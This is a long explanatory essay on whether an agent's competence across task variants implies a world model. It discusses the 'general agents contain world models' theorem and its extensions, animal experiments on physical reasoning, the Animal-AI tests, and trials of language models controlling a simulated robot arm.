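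The agent can do worse than the best possible policy, within a limit set by its failure rate δ. For every goal up to depth n, its probability of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the highest probability that any policy could achieve. If the best policy reaches a goal half the time and δ is 0.2, the agent must reach it at least 40% of the time.

### How the first move reveals a probability

Suppose a grip holds with probability 0.9, and a tester wants to infer this figure from the agent's behaviour. The tester sets an either-or goal. The agent must first give signal A or B, then try the grip 50 times, returning to the same starting state after each attempt. It succeeds if it gave signal A and at most k of the grips hold, or if it gave signal B and more than k hold. The goal fixes the action and the starting state for every attempt, so the agent can affect its chance of success only by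 choosing which signal to give.

The number of grips that hold follows a binomial distribution. The probability that at most 44 hold is about 0.38, so B is the better signal when k is 44. The probability that at most 45 hold is about 0.57, so A is better when k is 45. The tester asks the question for different values of k, finds that a perfect agent switches from B to A at 45, and divides 45 by 50 to get 0.9. The agent does not have to state a probability or carry out any grips.

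An imperfect agent may switch in the wrong place, but its failure rate limits how far off it can be. When k is 45, the right signal succeeds 57% of the time and the wrong one 43%, or about 76% as often. That is too low for an agent whose δ is 0.2, so this agent must also switch at 45. An agent whose δ is 0.5 could switch anywhere from 44 to 46, and the tester's estimate would lie between 0.88 and 0.92.

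### The error bound

For an agent with failure rate δ on goals up to depth n, where n is greater than 1, Richens and colleagues prove that the error in the recovered probability is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

where P is the true transition probability. Each attempt adds two steps to the goal (reach the state and take the action, then obtain the outcome), and the signal adds one, so 50 attempts correspond to a depth of 101. For the grip with P = 0.9, the bound gives these figures:

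| Depth n | Largest error if δ = 0.2 | Largest error if δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.47 | no useful limit |
| 10 | 0.16 | 0.45 |
| 101 | 0.05 | 0.13 |

At depth 2, an estimate for the agent with δ = 0.2 could be anywhere from 0.43 to 1, which hardly distinguishes a reliable grip from an unreliable one. At depth 101, it must be between 0.85 and 0.95. These ranges are worst cases, and the estimate is often much more accurate, as in the example of the 50 grips.

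For any failure rate below 1, the bound approaches zero as the depth increases. Even an agent with a tenth of the best possible success rate must have accurate information about the grip if it maintains that rate on long enough goals. It needs a depth of 801 to match the error of 0.05 that the better agent reaches at a depth of 101.

The factor P(1 − P) makes the bound small for moves that nearly always work. If the grip holds 99% of the time, the largest error at depth 101 is 0.016 for the agent with δ = 0.2, and if it never fails the tester recovers the probability exactly. The absolute error is just as small for rare outcomes, but it may be larger than the probability being estimated. Suppose a glass breaks in 1% of grips. The probability that it survives 50 grips is about 61%, so the best bet is that it won't break at all, as it would be if the glass never broke. A perfect agent would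 give the same answers in both cases, and its answers would change only if the chance of breaking were above about 1.4% per grip. Richens and colleagues conclude that agents with limited depth or accuracy need only a sparse model of the more common transitions. A robot could therefore be very competent on goals of this kind and have no information about the accidents that matter most.

The paper also concludes that there is no model-free path to general agents. Engineers can still use model-free training, but if it produces an agent this general, the agent's policy must encode the transition probabilities.

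### Recovering a model from simulated agents

Richens and colleagues tried the method on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, in which each action in each state had at most five possible outcomes. They trained ten agents for each amount of experience, which ranged from 500 to 10,000 steps of random behaviour. They then used a simplified version of the algorithm, which took only the agents' choices as input.

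Every agent completely failed some goals, so its maximum failure rate was 1 and the theorem's guarantee didn't apply. The algorithm still recovered fairly accurate models. With goals of depth 50, the average error fell from 0.157 for agents with 500 steps of experience to 0.034 for those with 10,000. Increasing the depth to 600 lowered the error for the most experienced agents only to 0.031, which suggests that most of the remaining error came from the agents' limited experience. In practice, a low average failure rate may therefore be enough to recover a fairly accurate model, even if the agent completely fails a few goals.

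The agents in this experiment were model-based. Each built an explicit model from its experience and used it to choose actions. The algorithm had no access to that model, so the experiment tests whether the algorithm can recover a model that is known to exist. It doesn't show that model-free training produces a world model. Applying the same method to a policy trained by behaviour cloning would be more informative for Bruce G's question.

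### Agents that seek only immediate results

A second theorem in the paper concerns myopic agents, which are competent only at goals that must be met in the next state. Even if such an agent is perfect at these goals, its policy gives no bounds on the environment's transition probabilities.

In the environment used in the proof, every action has the same effect, so any policy is optimal, whatever the probability of reaching a particular state. More generally, an agent with one immediate goal needs only to identify the action most likely to achieve it. If a firm grip holds more often than a loose one, the agent can choose the firm grip without any information about whether that grip holds 90% of the time or 30%.

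This is a problem for closed-loop tests, because a feedback controller makes a series of nearly myopic choices. It may complete a task of seventy-two commands, but the length of the task doesn't make it an agent with depth 72 in the theorem's sense. Such an agent must choose well among courses of action whose value depends on several later outcomes.

### Random choices, hidden states and simpler goals

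Real policies often include some randomness, and a robot's camera never shows everything. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to both cases.

For agents that choose at random, the proof requires δ to be below 0.5. An agent that picks its signal by tossing a coin always achieves at least half the best possible success rate on an either-or goal, but its choices reveal nothing about the probabilities. When δ is below 0.5, the agent has to favour the better signal whenever one is clearly better, so the tester can still recover the probabilities, although with lower guaranteed accuracy than for a deterministic agent.

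Cifuentes extends the result to hidden states and proves that it holds even if all states look identical to the agent. This is possible because the goals still refer to the true states. After its first signal, an agent can move at random until it reaches the right state and takes the right action, and it may achieve the goal without any sign of success. It needs the transition probability to choose the right signal, but it doesn't need to know which state it is in. Cifuentes notes that the result might no longer hold if slow success counted for less, since moving at random would then be a poor strategy. If the goals referred only to what the agent can observe, an optimal agent might not need the true probabilities.

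Cifuentes also simplifies the questions by using goals that can be met in only two ways, whereas the original goals can be met by a huge number of sequences, such as every order in which 45 of 50 grips could hold. For the grip with P = 0.9, a tester could ask the agent to choose between making r grips in a row that all hold and making one that fails. The probability of one failure is 0.1, which is lower than the probability of 21 successes in a row (0.109) but higher than that of 22 (0.098). A perfect agent therefore chooses the run of successes when r is 21 or less and the single failure when r is 22 or more. From this switch alone, the tester can infer that P is between about 0.897 and 0.901.

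*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) replaces the limit on failure for every goal with a limit on average failure over a set of goals. If an agent observes the full state and its average failure is low, the transition probabilities can be approximately recovered from it, even if it chooses at random. This result supports the pattern in the simulated experiment theoretically.

When Nayebi's agents can observe only part of the environment's state, they bet on what they will observe after a given sequence of actions. Low failure on these bets doesn't reveal the true transition probabilities without extra assumptions, because different hidden mechanisms can produce the same observations. For example, a cube held to the table by a magnet may look and behave exactly like one held by glue. Even for the probabilities of observations, a simple yes-or-no bet shows only whether an outcome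 is more or less likely than not. To recover the probability, the tester has to compare the outcome with a series of lotteries whose odds are known.

Another of Nayebi's theorems concerns memory and applies to tests with objects out of view. Suppose an arm has hidden a cube under one of two identical cups. The latest picture is the same in both cases, but the correct bet about what will appear when the arm lifts the left cup depends on where the cube is. A system whose memory doesn't distinguish the two cases must give the same answer in both, so if the cube is equally often under either cup, the system can't be right more than half the time. Reliable success on this variant is therefore strong evidence that the system keeps information about the hidden cube, which is a simple state model.

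All these results depend on which goals the agent faces. Nayebi notes that no theorem of this kind can prove that an agent makes distinctions its goals never test. A constant policy can do well on a set of bets in which one answer is almost always right, so a result based on such bets has the same weakness as the good regulator theorem.

### What competence at a narrower task implies

Many robots do only one task, so the theorems about general agents don't apply to them. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, measure how much an observer would learn about an environment by discovering which policy is best for a single task. The observer starts with no knowledge of the transition probabilities and treats all possible environments as equally likely. The task's rewards vary by state, and the agent tries to collect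 as much reward as possible over time.

The answer, in bits, is exactly the number of states multiplied by the base-2 logarithm of the number of actions. Almost every environment has exactly one best policy, which specifies the right action in every state. Before learning the policy, the observer has no reason to expect one action rather than another, so each state adds the information needed to pick one action from all those available. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions gives about 46 bits. A full description of the same environment needs 1,900 separate probabilities, so a perfect policy for one task reveals only a tiny part of it.

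Harwood and colleagues make no claim about how the agent represents this information. A list of the best action in each state contains all 46 bits, but few people would call it a model. The result applies only to optimal, deterministic policies without memory, in environments that the agent observes completely. It also assumes that the observer starts out treating all environments as equally likely, which is unrealistic for a tabletop. Under that assumption, what happens to a cube in one position gives no clue to what will happen an inch away, whereas physical objects behave much the same across the whole table. The exact number of bits therefore doesn't apply to a robot arm.

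*Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to Bruce G's setting. An affordance is an action that a situation makes possible. For example, a block affords lifting only when nothing is on top of it. The paper considers actions such as "pick up the orange block", which existing controllers carry out, and proves that an agent competent at long tasks made from such actions encodes a partial world model. The model need only cover the results of the actions that a situation affords.

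The theorem allows the agent to do badly on a small share of tasks, so its guarantee is probabilistic. Suppose an agent plans to depth 101, and its success rate is within 20 percentage points of the best possible on 95% of tasks. Then the chance that an error in the recovered model exceeds about 0.11 is at most 3%. This calculation assumes that failures on different tasks are independent, which is often untrue for robots. For example, a system that can't handle transparent objects will fail every task that includes one, and the tester's questions about those objects may all get misleading answers.

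The paper describes its goals as language-conditioned, but the goals in the proof are logical formulas, and the paper does not address how a system turns a sentence into a goal. In the accompanying experiments, the task was a text instruction to move blocks close together on a simulated table. Khetarpal and colleagues prompted a language model to predict the results of actions, and a search program used the predictions to choose what to do. With three blocks, a search over all actions found no successful outcome within its limit of four simulations. When the language model first narrowed the choice to afforded actions, the search needed 2.75 simulations on average, and the robot finished in five steps. These averages come from only four runs. The results suggest that a partial model can be useful for planning, but they don't test the theorem, because nobody recovered a model from a competent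 policy.

### New goals and changed environments

The theorem of Richens and colleagues covers only those of Bruce G's variants that have new goals, because it assumes that the states, actions and transition probabilities stay the same. If the researchers tell the arm to put the red cubes in bucket 1 instead of the blue ones, closing the claw on a cube has the same effect as before. Replacing the cubes with wet soap changes what happens when the claw closes, so the theorem doesn't cover that variant. A command that the system has never used, such as "Rotate Claw X Degrees", is a new action with its own transition probabilities, and competence with the old commands doesn't imply that the system has any information about them.

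A related theorem, from Richens and Everitt's *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), shows that an agent able to adapt to a large enough range of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model, which includes which variables influence which others. Richens and colleagues argue that adapting to such changes requires strictly more knowledge than reaching new goals.

Suppose that whenever a robot arm pushes a tray, the tray tilts and a ball on it rolls to the left, all within one time step. A system can predict this result without information about whether the tilt moves the ball or the weight of the moving ball tilts the tray. The prediction is enough for any goal about the tray and the ball, because the two always change together. Now suppose an engineer bolts the tray in place. A push will still make the ball roll if the ball was tilting the tray, but not if the tilt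 was moving the ball. A system needs the direction of cause and effect to predict which will happen, and success on the original goals doesn't show that it has this information.

Success after a physical change is therefore evidence of something that success with new instructions can't establish. But Bruce G's more ambitious variants do more than alter a known environment. Bolting down a tray changes how familiar variables affect each other, while a second arm with a different gripper adds new variables and actions, which a theorem about adapting to changes in the old variables doesn't automatically cover.

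Transition probabilities, even perfect ones, also can't answer every causal question. Nayebi proves that they don't in general determine counterfactuals, or what would have happened if the agent had acted differently on the same occasion. For example, if a loose grip and a firm grip each hold a cube half the time, the probabilities don't determine whether a cube that just slipped from the loose grip would have stayed in the firm one.

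### Why ordinary variants don't satisfy the theorem

The theorem doesn't prove Bruce G's claim, even if "many versions of the task" counts as a wide range of goals. The proof needs goals for which the best choice changes when the probability of an outcome changes, and most of the variants Bruce G describes aren't like that. For example, a good policy for sorting cubes closes the claw, checks the picture and tries again if the claw is empty. It gives the same commands whether the grip holds 90% or 60% of the time, so nobody could recover that probability from the policy's success, however many cubes it sorts.

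Following Cifuentes, researchers could design a variant with two bells on the table and instruct the system either to ring the left bell and then lift a vase successfully ten times in a row, or to ring the right bell and then attempt one lift that fails. Changing the number of lifts would show where the system switches bells. A less artificial variant might offer two arms, a limited number of moves and a choice between a quick, risky route and a slow, safe one. This would be less precise, but it would show whether the system's choices follow the real chances of success.

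Researchers could not run enough of these tests to cover the whole environment. The proof needs a separate group of goals for each combination of starting state, action and next state. With roughly 10^45 layouts and ten commands, the sorting task has about 10^91 combinations. Most are physically impossible, but the rest are still far too many to test. Researchers can test a small sample and infer that the system would do equally well on the rest, but they would need the same kind of statistical inference without the theorem. The proof derives a world model from general competence, which success on thirty-six variants does not establish.

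Bruce G also measures success against typical people, while the theorem's benchmark is the best possible policy. People might be poor at judging whether 45 or 46 of 50 grips will hold, so a system could match them and still have a high failure rate as the theorem defines it.

Manipulating objects on a real table violates several of the other assumptions. Positions are continuous, although researchers can divide them into small squares. The camera doesn't show an object's weight or how slippery it is. The theorem also requires every state to be reachable from every other, but the arm can't repair a broken glass or retrieve a cube that has rolled off the table. Researchers can reset the table between runs, but the proof's goals involve repeated attempts within one run. The theorem therefore supports Bruce G's general idea but doesn't guarantee its conclusion for any actual robot trial.

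### Containing a model and using one

If an agent did satisfy every condition, the title *General agents contain world models* would apply to it, but "contain" here means that someone can calculate the transition probabilities from the agent's choices. In this sense, a bus timetable contains the average speeds of the buses. It lists only times, but anyone who knows the distances between stops can work out the speeds. Similarly, the agent in the grip example only gives signals, and the tester finds the switching point and does the division.

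A table of stored responses could therefore contain a world model too. If it listed a good first signal for every value of k, the tester could recover the probability of 0.9 by questioning it. The theorem shows that whoever or whatever filled in the table must have had information about the grip. It doesn't show that anything inside the system predicts the result of closing the claw before the system acts.

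Richens and colleagues acknowledge this limit, writing that the theorem establishes a world model in the agent's policy, "not its specific use (e.g. for planning)". The theorem can support Bruce G's assertions that the system has a model and that the model matches the world, at least for the transitions that the goals test, but it doesn't directly support the assertions that the system uses the model to choose its moves and plans with it.

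The fact that this information affects behaviour doesn't show that the agent uses it to choose. If the grip held only 60% of the time, a competent agent would switch signals at 30 instead of 45, but this compares two agents that learned in different environments and leaves open how either of them chooses. Training might have adjusted one network to give the right signal for each value of k separately, while another estimates how often the grip holds and compares the two bets whenever it receives a new goal. Only the second network plans, but both give the tester the same signals. To tell them apart, researchers would have to look inside the networks or find goals on which their behaviour differs.

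The paper also considers agents whose models are wrong. If the tester assumes that an agent chooses well according to its own model, instead of according to the real environment, the same calculation recovers that model, including its mistakes. On this reading, an agent that switches at 30 when the grip really holds 90% of the time would have a model in which the grip holds about 60% of the time. This could help explain a failure, but it assumes that the agent has a model and acts on it, which is what Bruce G's test is supposed to determine.

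An agent might also contain a model that it can't use for some goals. The proof requires competence only on a small family of either-or goals. A tester could in principle use an agent's answers to these to recover every transition probability, then give the probabilities to an ordinary planning program to find a way to stack the cubes. The agent itself might be unable to stack them, because the proof doesn't require it to combine what its answers reveal into a plan for a different kind of goal.

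## Animal experiments with changed physical puzzles

Psychologists who study animals have long faced the problem that Bruce G's test raises. They teach an animal to solve a physical puzzle, change the puzzle, and must then decide whether success on the new version shows an understanding of physics or only a simpler rule that works in both. In their best-known puzzle, the trap tube, food lies inside a clear horizontal tube, next to a hole in the tube's floor with a closed container beneath it. The animal has to push the food out with a stick. If it pushes from the wrong end, the food drops into the container and the trial ends, so the animal sees its mistake too late to correct it.

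### The distance rule

In *Lack of comprehension of cause-effect relations in tool-using capuchin monkeys (Cebus apella)*, Visalberghi and Limongelli (1994) gave the trap tube to four monkeys that could already push food out of a plain tube. After 140 trials, three still performed at chance. The fourth, Rb, succeeded in 95% of the last 60 trials.

The trap was in the middle of the tube, so the food beside it was always closer to one end. Rb could therefore succeed by always putting the stick into the end farther from the food, without knowing what the trap does. When the experimenters moved the trap away from the middle, so that following this rule would push the food into it, Rb succeeded in only 20% of trials. Choosing an end at random would have succeeded in about 50%, so the low score is good evidence that Rb was following the distance rule.

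The experimenters also turned the tube upside down, so the trap was above the food and could catch nothing. Martin-Ordas and Call (2009) report in *Assessing Generalization Within and Between Trap Tasks in the Great Apes* that Rb still avoided the trap. The inverted tube became the standard control in later studies.

Chimpanzees did somewhat better. In *Comprehension of cause-effect relations in a tool-using task by chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes)*, Limongelli, Boysen and Visalberghi (1995) found that two of five learned to avoid the trap. When the trap was off-centre, one made a mistake only on its first attempt, and the other made three mistakes in 30 trials. Limongelli and colleagues concluded that these two were not using the distance rule and probably understood how their action affected the food. However, a chimpanzee could also have started with the distance rule and replaced it after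 an error or two.

The psychologist Daniel Povinelli was more sceptical. In experiments he described in *Folk Physics for Apes* (2000), only one of four chimpanzees, Megan, learned to avoid the trap. With the tube inverted, she still put the stick into the end farther from the food in 39 of 40 trials. Povinelli concluded that chimpanzees learn which events go together but don't use ideas of unobservable causes, such as gravity or force, to explain why.

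The inverted tube was a poor control, because people behave the same way. Ten university students tried to push a sweet out of similar tubes, and all avoided every working trap. When the trap was harmless and the sweet was closer to one end, they inserted the stick at the end farther from the sweet in 36 of 40 trials, which gave it the shorter distance to travel. Other students saw drawings of a table with two rakes, either of which they could use to pull food towards them. Most chose the rake on the side without a hole, even when the hole on the other side was too far from the food's path to catch it, and said that this was safer.

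Nobody would conclude that these students didn't understand holes. An animal loses nothing by avoiding a harmless trap, so it may do so whether or not it understands the trap, and the likelihood ratio is close to 1. A changed puzzle is informative only if an animal following the simpler rule would lose the food.

### Reversing the meaning of a cue

*Investigating Physical Cognition in Rooks Corvus frugilegus* (Amanda Seed, Tebbich, Emery and Clayton, 2006) describes a puzzle that meets this condition. Each of eight rooks could pull food along a tube towards either of two traps. One trap had a black disc across the bottom, so food that fell in stayed there. The other was harmless. In design A it had a disc across the top and the food slid over it, and in design B it had no disc and the food fell through, within the bird's reach.

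Seven rooks learned to avoid the working trap in 30 to 140 trials, and those that had learned one design immediately solved the other. But they could have been following the rule "avoid the trap with a disc at the bottom". The experimenters therefore built two more designs from the two harmless traps. In design C, they blocked both ends of the tube, so the bird had to move the food away from the disc and let it fall through the open trap. In design D, they lowered the tube onto the shelf, so food in the open trap was out of reach and the bird had to pull it over the disc instead. No fixed response to the disc could solve both designs.

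Six of the seven rooks performed at chance on both designs, and the seventh, a female, solved both. If solving a design requires 15 correct choices out of 20, a guessing bird would solve both about once in 2,300 attempts, so luck is an unlikely explanation even with seven birds. She might have learned a new rule for each design within its 20 trials, but that would have been faster than any of the birds learned the original task. The study calls her result suggestive evidence of sophisticated physical cognition, which might consist of abstracting a rule rather than understanding unobservable forces.

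*Causal Knowledge in Corvids, Primates, and Children* (Seed, Hanus and Call, 2011) describes a similar experiment with eight chimpanzees, which moved the food with their fingers. Again only one animal solved designs C and D. But the experienced chimpanzees quickly solved a new box of a different size, shape, colour and material, while all but one of a group without experience failed to solve it within 150 trials. The experienced group must have learned something that didn't depend on the first box's appearance, even though most of them couldn't apply it to designs C and D.

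Results from New Caledonian crows, which make tools in the wild, are more complicated. *Folk Physics for Crows?* (Taylor, 2020) reviews experiments in which three of six crows learned to avoid the trap in a tube. They still succeeded after the experimenters removed visible details such as the blue rim of the hole, so they weren't relying on those details. They stopped avoiding the trap when the tube was upside down, so they weren't simply avoiding every hole. They also solved the table with two rakes, which looks different from the tube. Eight other crows with no experience of the tube failed the table task, so an inborn tendency to avoid holes doesn't explain the transfer.

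The three crows still failed when a tube had two holes and only one of them had a base that would hold the food. Taylor infers that they had learned how food behaves near a hole, but not that the hole and the base matter because objects fall. In other experiments, crows that had learned to operate a platform with their beaks dropped objects onto it when it was out of reach, but they did not prefer heavy objects, which worked, to light ones, which didn't. Yet New Caledonian crows in a different experiment worked out how heavy objects were by watching them move in a breeze. The same species can evidently use information about weight in one task and ignore it in another, so success on one family of variants is a poor guide to success on a different family.

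Martin-Ordas and Call gave apes a test that didn't require them to learn any new movement. An experimenter hid food under one of two upside-down cups and slid each cup across a hole in a platform. Clear plastic covered one hole and the other was open. Food under the cup that crossed the open hole would have fallen, so it had to be under the other cup. The 31 apes chose correctly more often than chance, even on the first trial. They didn't do so when both holes were covered during the sliding and the experimenter opened one afterwards. The final scene was the same in both cases, so the apes weren't just avoiding a cup next to an open hole. Their choice depended on whether the food would have fallen during the sliding, which is fairly direct evidence of a predictive model.

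### How easily an animal can fail

Small changes in the equipment had large effects. Seed and colleagues review experiments with 20 chimpanzees, which performed at chance on the table when they had to choose between two rakes already in position. When they had a single rake that they could place themselves, 80% raked from the correct side on their first trial.

Mulcahy and Call let ten apes pull the food through the trap tube as well as push it. Three learned to avoid the trap, and all three stopped avoiding it when it was upside down. But the same apes failed the original task, in which they had to push. Horner and Whiten (2007), in *Learning From Others' Mistakes?*, take this as a sign that they didn't fully understand the trap, though pushing food away may just be difficult for a hungry ape. In Horner and Whiten's study, children aged three and four also had trouble with the trap tube,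 although children can solve simpler tasks involving gravity and contact by age three. As with a robot arm, a subject may fail because of the controls or because of the number of things it has to keep track of at once.

### Physical causes or learned cues

Seed and colleagues argue that the successful animals used physical properties, such as whether a surface is continuous or a barrier is solid. Their evidence includes an experiment that preserved a visual cue but removed its physical meaning. Six chimpanzees and six bonobos chose between two strings with food at the far end, one unbroken and one with a gap in the middle. Eight of the twelve learned to pull the unbroken string. In a second version, a lid hid the middle of both strings, and the experimenters stuck a broken and an unbroken string on top of it in the matching positions. The gap was just as visible and the rewards were the same,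 but none of the twelve apes solved this version in 100 trials.

An animal that merely associated a gap with failure should have found the two versions about equally easy. Young children had similar difficulty with the lid. But the result doesn't prove that the apes understood connection, because they would have performed the same way if they tended to attend only to a string they could pull.

Povinelli and Henley (2020) reject this whole approach, arguing that more task variants will never lead to strong inferences about causal reasoning. They gave seven chimpanzees, all expert tool users, a rope around a peg on a block that carried food. When the rope was a closed loop, every ape succeeded every time. When the rope was untied and draped around the peg, pulling one end slid it off, so the ape had to grasp both ends. Five of the seven mastered this within three trials.

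Povinelli and Henley deny that this shows any concept of force. The apes only had to register that the block stays still when they pull one length and moves when they pull two. The same objection applies to every variant, because a new task has to resemble the animal's past experience enough to make sense to it, and this resemblance might then explain its success. Nobody has a principled way of choosing a task that is familiar enough for the animal to understand but too unfamiliar for perceptual learning to solve. They conclude that even perfect performance from the first trial wouldn't be strong evidence of higher-order reasoning, by which they mean reasoning with abstract concepts such as weight or force.

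This argument is convincing about the concept of gravity but less so about variants in general. "Perceptual learning" covers a huge number of rules, and each rule predicts failure somewhere, as "avoid the disc" did in designs C and D. If a sceptic can choose a new rule after each result, perceptual learning can explain any outcome without predicting it.

Bruce G's claim also doesn't require an abstract concept of force. If an ape expects the block to stay still when it pulls one end and to move when it pulls both, it already has a small predictive model. But the ape might instead have learned a habit of grabbing both lengths of any rope on a peg. By the end of the experiment, six of the apes began both kinds of trial by grabbing both lengths in about 80% of sessions, although pulling one length of the loop could be enough. Success with the rope therefore doesn't show whether the apes had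 learned the predictive model or the habit.

### Separating a model from a habit

Two designs developed with rats address this question more directly. In both, researchers change what the animal wants after it has learned about its surroundings, then observe its behaviour before new rewards can train a new response.

The first is latent learning, which Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik studied in 1930 with three groups of rats in a maze. Macmillan's *Latent Learning* summarizes the results. One group found food at the end of the maze from the first day, and its errors fell steadily. A second group never found food and kept making many errors. The third group first found food on day 11, and its errors dropped sharply on day 12. According to a University of Central Florida textbook, it had caught up with the first group by day 12.

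If the rats learned only by repeating turns that had led to food, the third group on day 12 should have performed like the first group on day 2, because each had found food once. Its much better performance suggests that the rats had learned where the turns led before they had a reason to use the information. Tolman called this a cognitive map. In robotics terms, it is a predictive model of which place follows each turn, which the rats could apply to a goal that appeared later. The group that never found food also wandered the maze for those ten days, and its errors stayed high, so any calming effect of the wandering doesn't seem to explain the improvement.

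The second design is outcome devaluation. In 1981, Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained hungry rats to press a lever for sugar pellets. They then made some of the rats ill after eating the pellets, by injecting them with lithium chloride, until those rats ate fewer pellets. Finally, they gave the rats access to the lever again, but pressing it produced nothing. A rat that presses only out of habit should press as often as before, because the lever looks the same and pressing it has never made the rat ill. A rat that expects a pellet but no longer wants one should press less. The rats that had been made ill did press less.

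The pellets must be withheld during the test, because otherwise a rat with only a habit could press, taste the pellet and learn to stop. Switching off the camera after the first picture in a robot trial serves the same purpose. Later experiments also ruled out a general loss of appetite as an explanation. Thirsty rats learned several responses that earned differently flavoured rewards, and the experimenters then paired one flavour with illness or with sugar. In a test without rewards, the rats made the responses that had earned that flavour less often after illness and more often after sugar. They must have had information about which response produced which flavour.

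Devaluation reveals a model of only one step, from an action to its immediate result. The maze result is better evidence that the rat can work out a sequence of actions. Researchers could adapt both designs to a robot arm. For the maze design, they could let a system move objects around without a goal, then give it one. For devaluation, they could reward the system for using a certain bucket and later show it, away from the arm, that the bucket leaks. A new written instruction alone would be a weaker test, because a policy trained on many instructions may already have learned a response to the new one.

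### The Animal-AI tests

The Animal-AI Olympics, a 2019 competition, applied the methods of animal psychology to AI. *A Little Less Conversation, A Little More Action, Please* (Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues, 2024) describes how more than 60 entrants built agents for a simulated arena with walls, ramps, tunnels and movable blocks. The agents had to collect green and yellow balls in tasks that were based on animal experiments and that the entrants had not seen. The organisers wrote 300 tests, each in three versions, and arranged them in ten levels. The first level requires an agent to go to a ball, the eighth to remember objects that are out of sight, and the tenth to use tools.

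The competition met Bruce G's secrecy condition, but entrants could train their agents in the same arena, which made the tasks less novel. The organisers published the tests afterwards, so a high score today could also reflect training on the tasks themselves.

In 2024, Mecattaf and colleagues gave 40 of the tasks to three language models that accept images: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The models wrote short scripts of commands such as "Go" and "Turn", and received a new picture after each script. The researchers compared the models with 59 children aged six to ten who had done the same tasks, and with the ten best entrants from 2019. The models completed some tasks in the first two levels but very few of the harder tasks. The children did clearly better overall, and no model beat the best entrants on any level. Adding a worked example to the instructions made no notable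 difference on the three easiest levels.

The low scores are weak evidence that these models lacked a world model. A model that turned by 180 degrees saw only the final view, so it could miss a ball to its side. Models often lined themselves up almost correctly but narrowly missed the ball, and could then need extra moves to reorient before trying again. The researchers also limited each run to 30 scripts to save money, whereas the children could respond continuously and learn from one task to the next. All three models date from 2024, and developers have since replaced them with far more capable ones, so the scores are mainly of historical interest.

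The levels would also provide different kinds of evidence if a current system passed them. An agent can reach a visible ball using only feedback, by turning until the ball is in the centre of the picture and moving forward. To find a ball that has rolled behind a wall, it has to retain information about something it can no longer see. A high total score could come mostly from tasks of the first kind, so the results for each level are more informative than the total.

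## Language models in control of a robot arm

A commenter on the post made the first attempt at something like Bruce G's test, without a robot or a camera, by writing a puzzle in coordinates and giving it to ChatGPT and then to GPT-4. The goal was to use a claw to put a banana on top of a book. Seen from the side, the banana was a rough ellipse from 1 to 9 cm along the table, and the book was a rectangle from 8 to 18 cm. Both were 3 cm high. The claw was 4 cm tall, moved 1 cm at a time and had to overlap 3 cm of the banana's height when it closed. The model had to write the whole sequence of positions and grip commands in advance.

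A correct solution lowers the centre of the claw to a height of 2 cm, closes it, and lifts the banana by at least 3 cm before moving it over the book. ChatGPT closed the claw at the banana's left tip and carried it to the far edge of the book, so the banana would have ended up beside the book. GPT-4 chose a good place to release the banana, but closed the claw 1 cm too high and lifted it by only 1 cm, so the banana would have hit the book. When the commenter asked about the grip, GPT-4 corrected the claw's height, but the banana would still have hit the book.

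Bruce G then noticed a flaw in the puzzle. The banana ended at 9 cm and the book began at 8 cm, so the two solid objects overlapped before the claw moved. Trying the puzzle on a person would probably have exposed this flaw. The commenter removed the overlap and tried again, and GPT-4 moved the banana sideways without lifting it at all. The failure therefore can't be explained by the flaw, or by poor vision, because the puzzle gave every position exactly. GPT-4's plans ignored what happens when a moving object hits a solid one. This is some evidence against an accurate predictive model, but it comes from only a few attempts by a 2023 system.

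### Direct control of a simulated arm

In July 2026, Berman and colleagues published much more extensive trials for Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. The arm was a simulated Franka Panda, which has seven joints and a fixed base. The tasks came from LIBERO, a public benchmark with kitchen scenes and instructions such as "put the plate on the stove".

For each move, the language model wrote seven numbers that specified the gripper's motion. It then received new images and readings from the gripper's force sensors. It never received the objects' coordinates, so it had to find the plate in the image and estimate its distance before lining up the gripper, grasping the plate and carrying it to the stove. A mistake at any stage could spoil the attempt, but the model could usually correct it.

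Each model made 200 attempts, five at each of 40 tasks. Full success rates ranged from 0% for several models to 5.5% (11 attempts) for Claude Mythos Preview. By the rule of three, a model with no successes in 200 attempts probably has a true success rate below 1.5%.

There was more progress in the intermediate stages. Claude Opus 4.6 reached, touched and grasped the right object much more often than Opus 4 and Opus 4.1. Mythos Preview touched and grasped objects less often than Opus 4.6 but completed more tasks, because Opus 4.6 made more mistakes and adjustments. A score for partial progress can therefore rank two models differently from a score for finished tasks, and Bruce G's claim is about finished tasks.

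### The effect of a pointing aid

Berman and colleagues also tested whether the models were failing because they couldn't see well enough. On ten of the tasks, they gave the models a cursor, a small red X on the image from the gripper's camera. The model could move the X and look up which object was at that point and how far away it was. With five attempts per task, Mythos Preview's successes rose from 3 in 50 (6%) to 16 in 50 (32%). A difference this large would rarely arise by chance, and every other model improved substantially too.

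Two other aids had almost no effect: a depth map, which shows distances across the whole image, and an overlay that marked and labelled each object. Both contain much the same information as the cursor, but the model has to extract it from an image. The models could apparently make good use of a distance when given it directly.

The cursor gives information about the present scene but not about what a move will do. So in the extra runs that succeeded with the cursor, the model could already choose moves well enough but had lacked an accurate state model. Someone who saw only the 6% result could easily have blamed the failures on a missing predictive model.

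A single failure is weak evidence against Bruce G's claim, and a failure without the cursor is almost no evidence. Suppose a researcher gives the claim a probability of 0.3 and assumes that systems that don't fit it always fail. If a system that does fit it would succeed in 6% of attempts without the cursor and 32% with it, one failure lowers the probability to 0.29 without the cursor and to 0.23 with it.

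The gain is not good evidence for planning either. The cursor supplies the distance to an object, which would also help a simple feedback controller that moves towards the object until the distance reaches zero. Even with the cursor, Mythos Preview failed in 34 of the 50 attempts, and the success rate alone doesn't show why.

Berman and colleagues compared how well models did with images and with text descriptions written by Gemini 3.1. Older Claude models did better with the descriptions, which suggests that they had trouble reading spatial detail from images. Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 did slightly worse with the descriptions, so they must have been getting useful information from the images that the descriptions left out.

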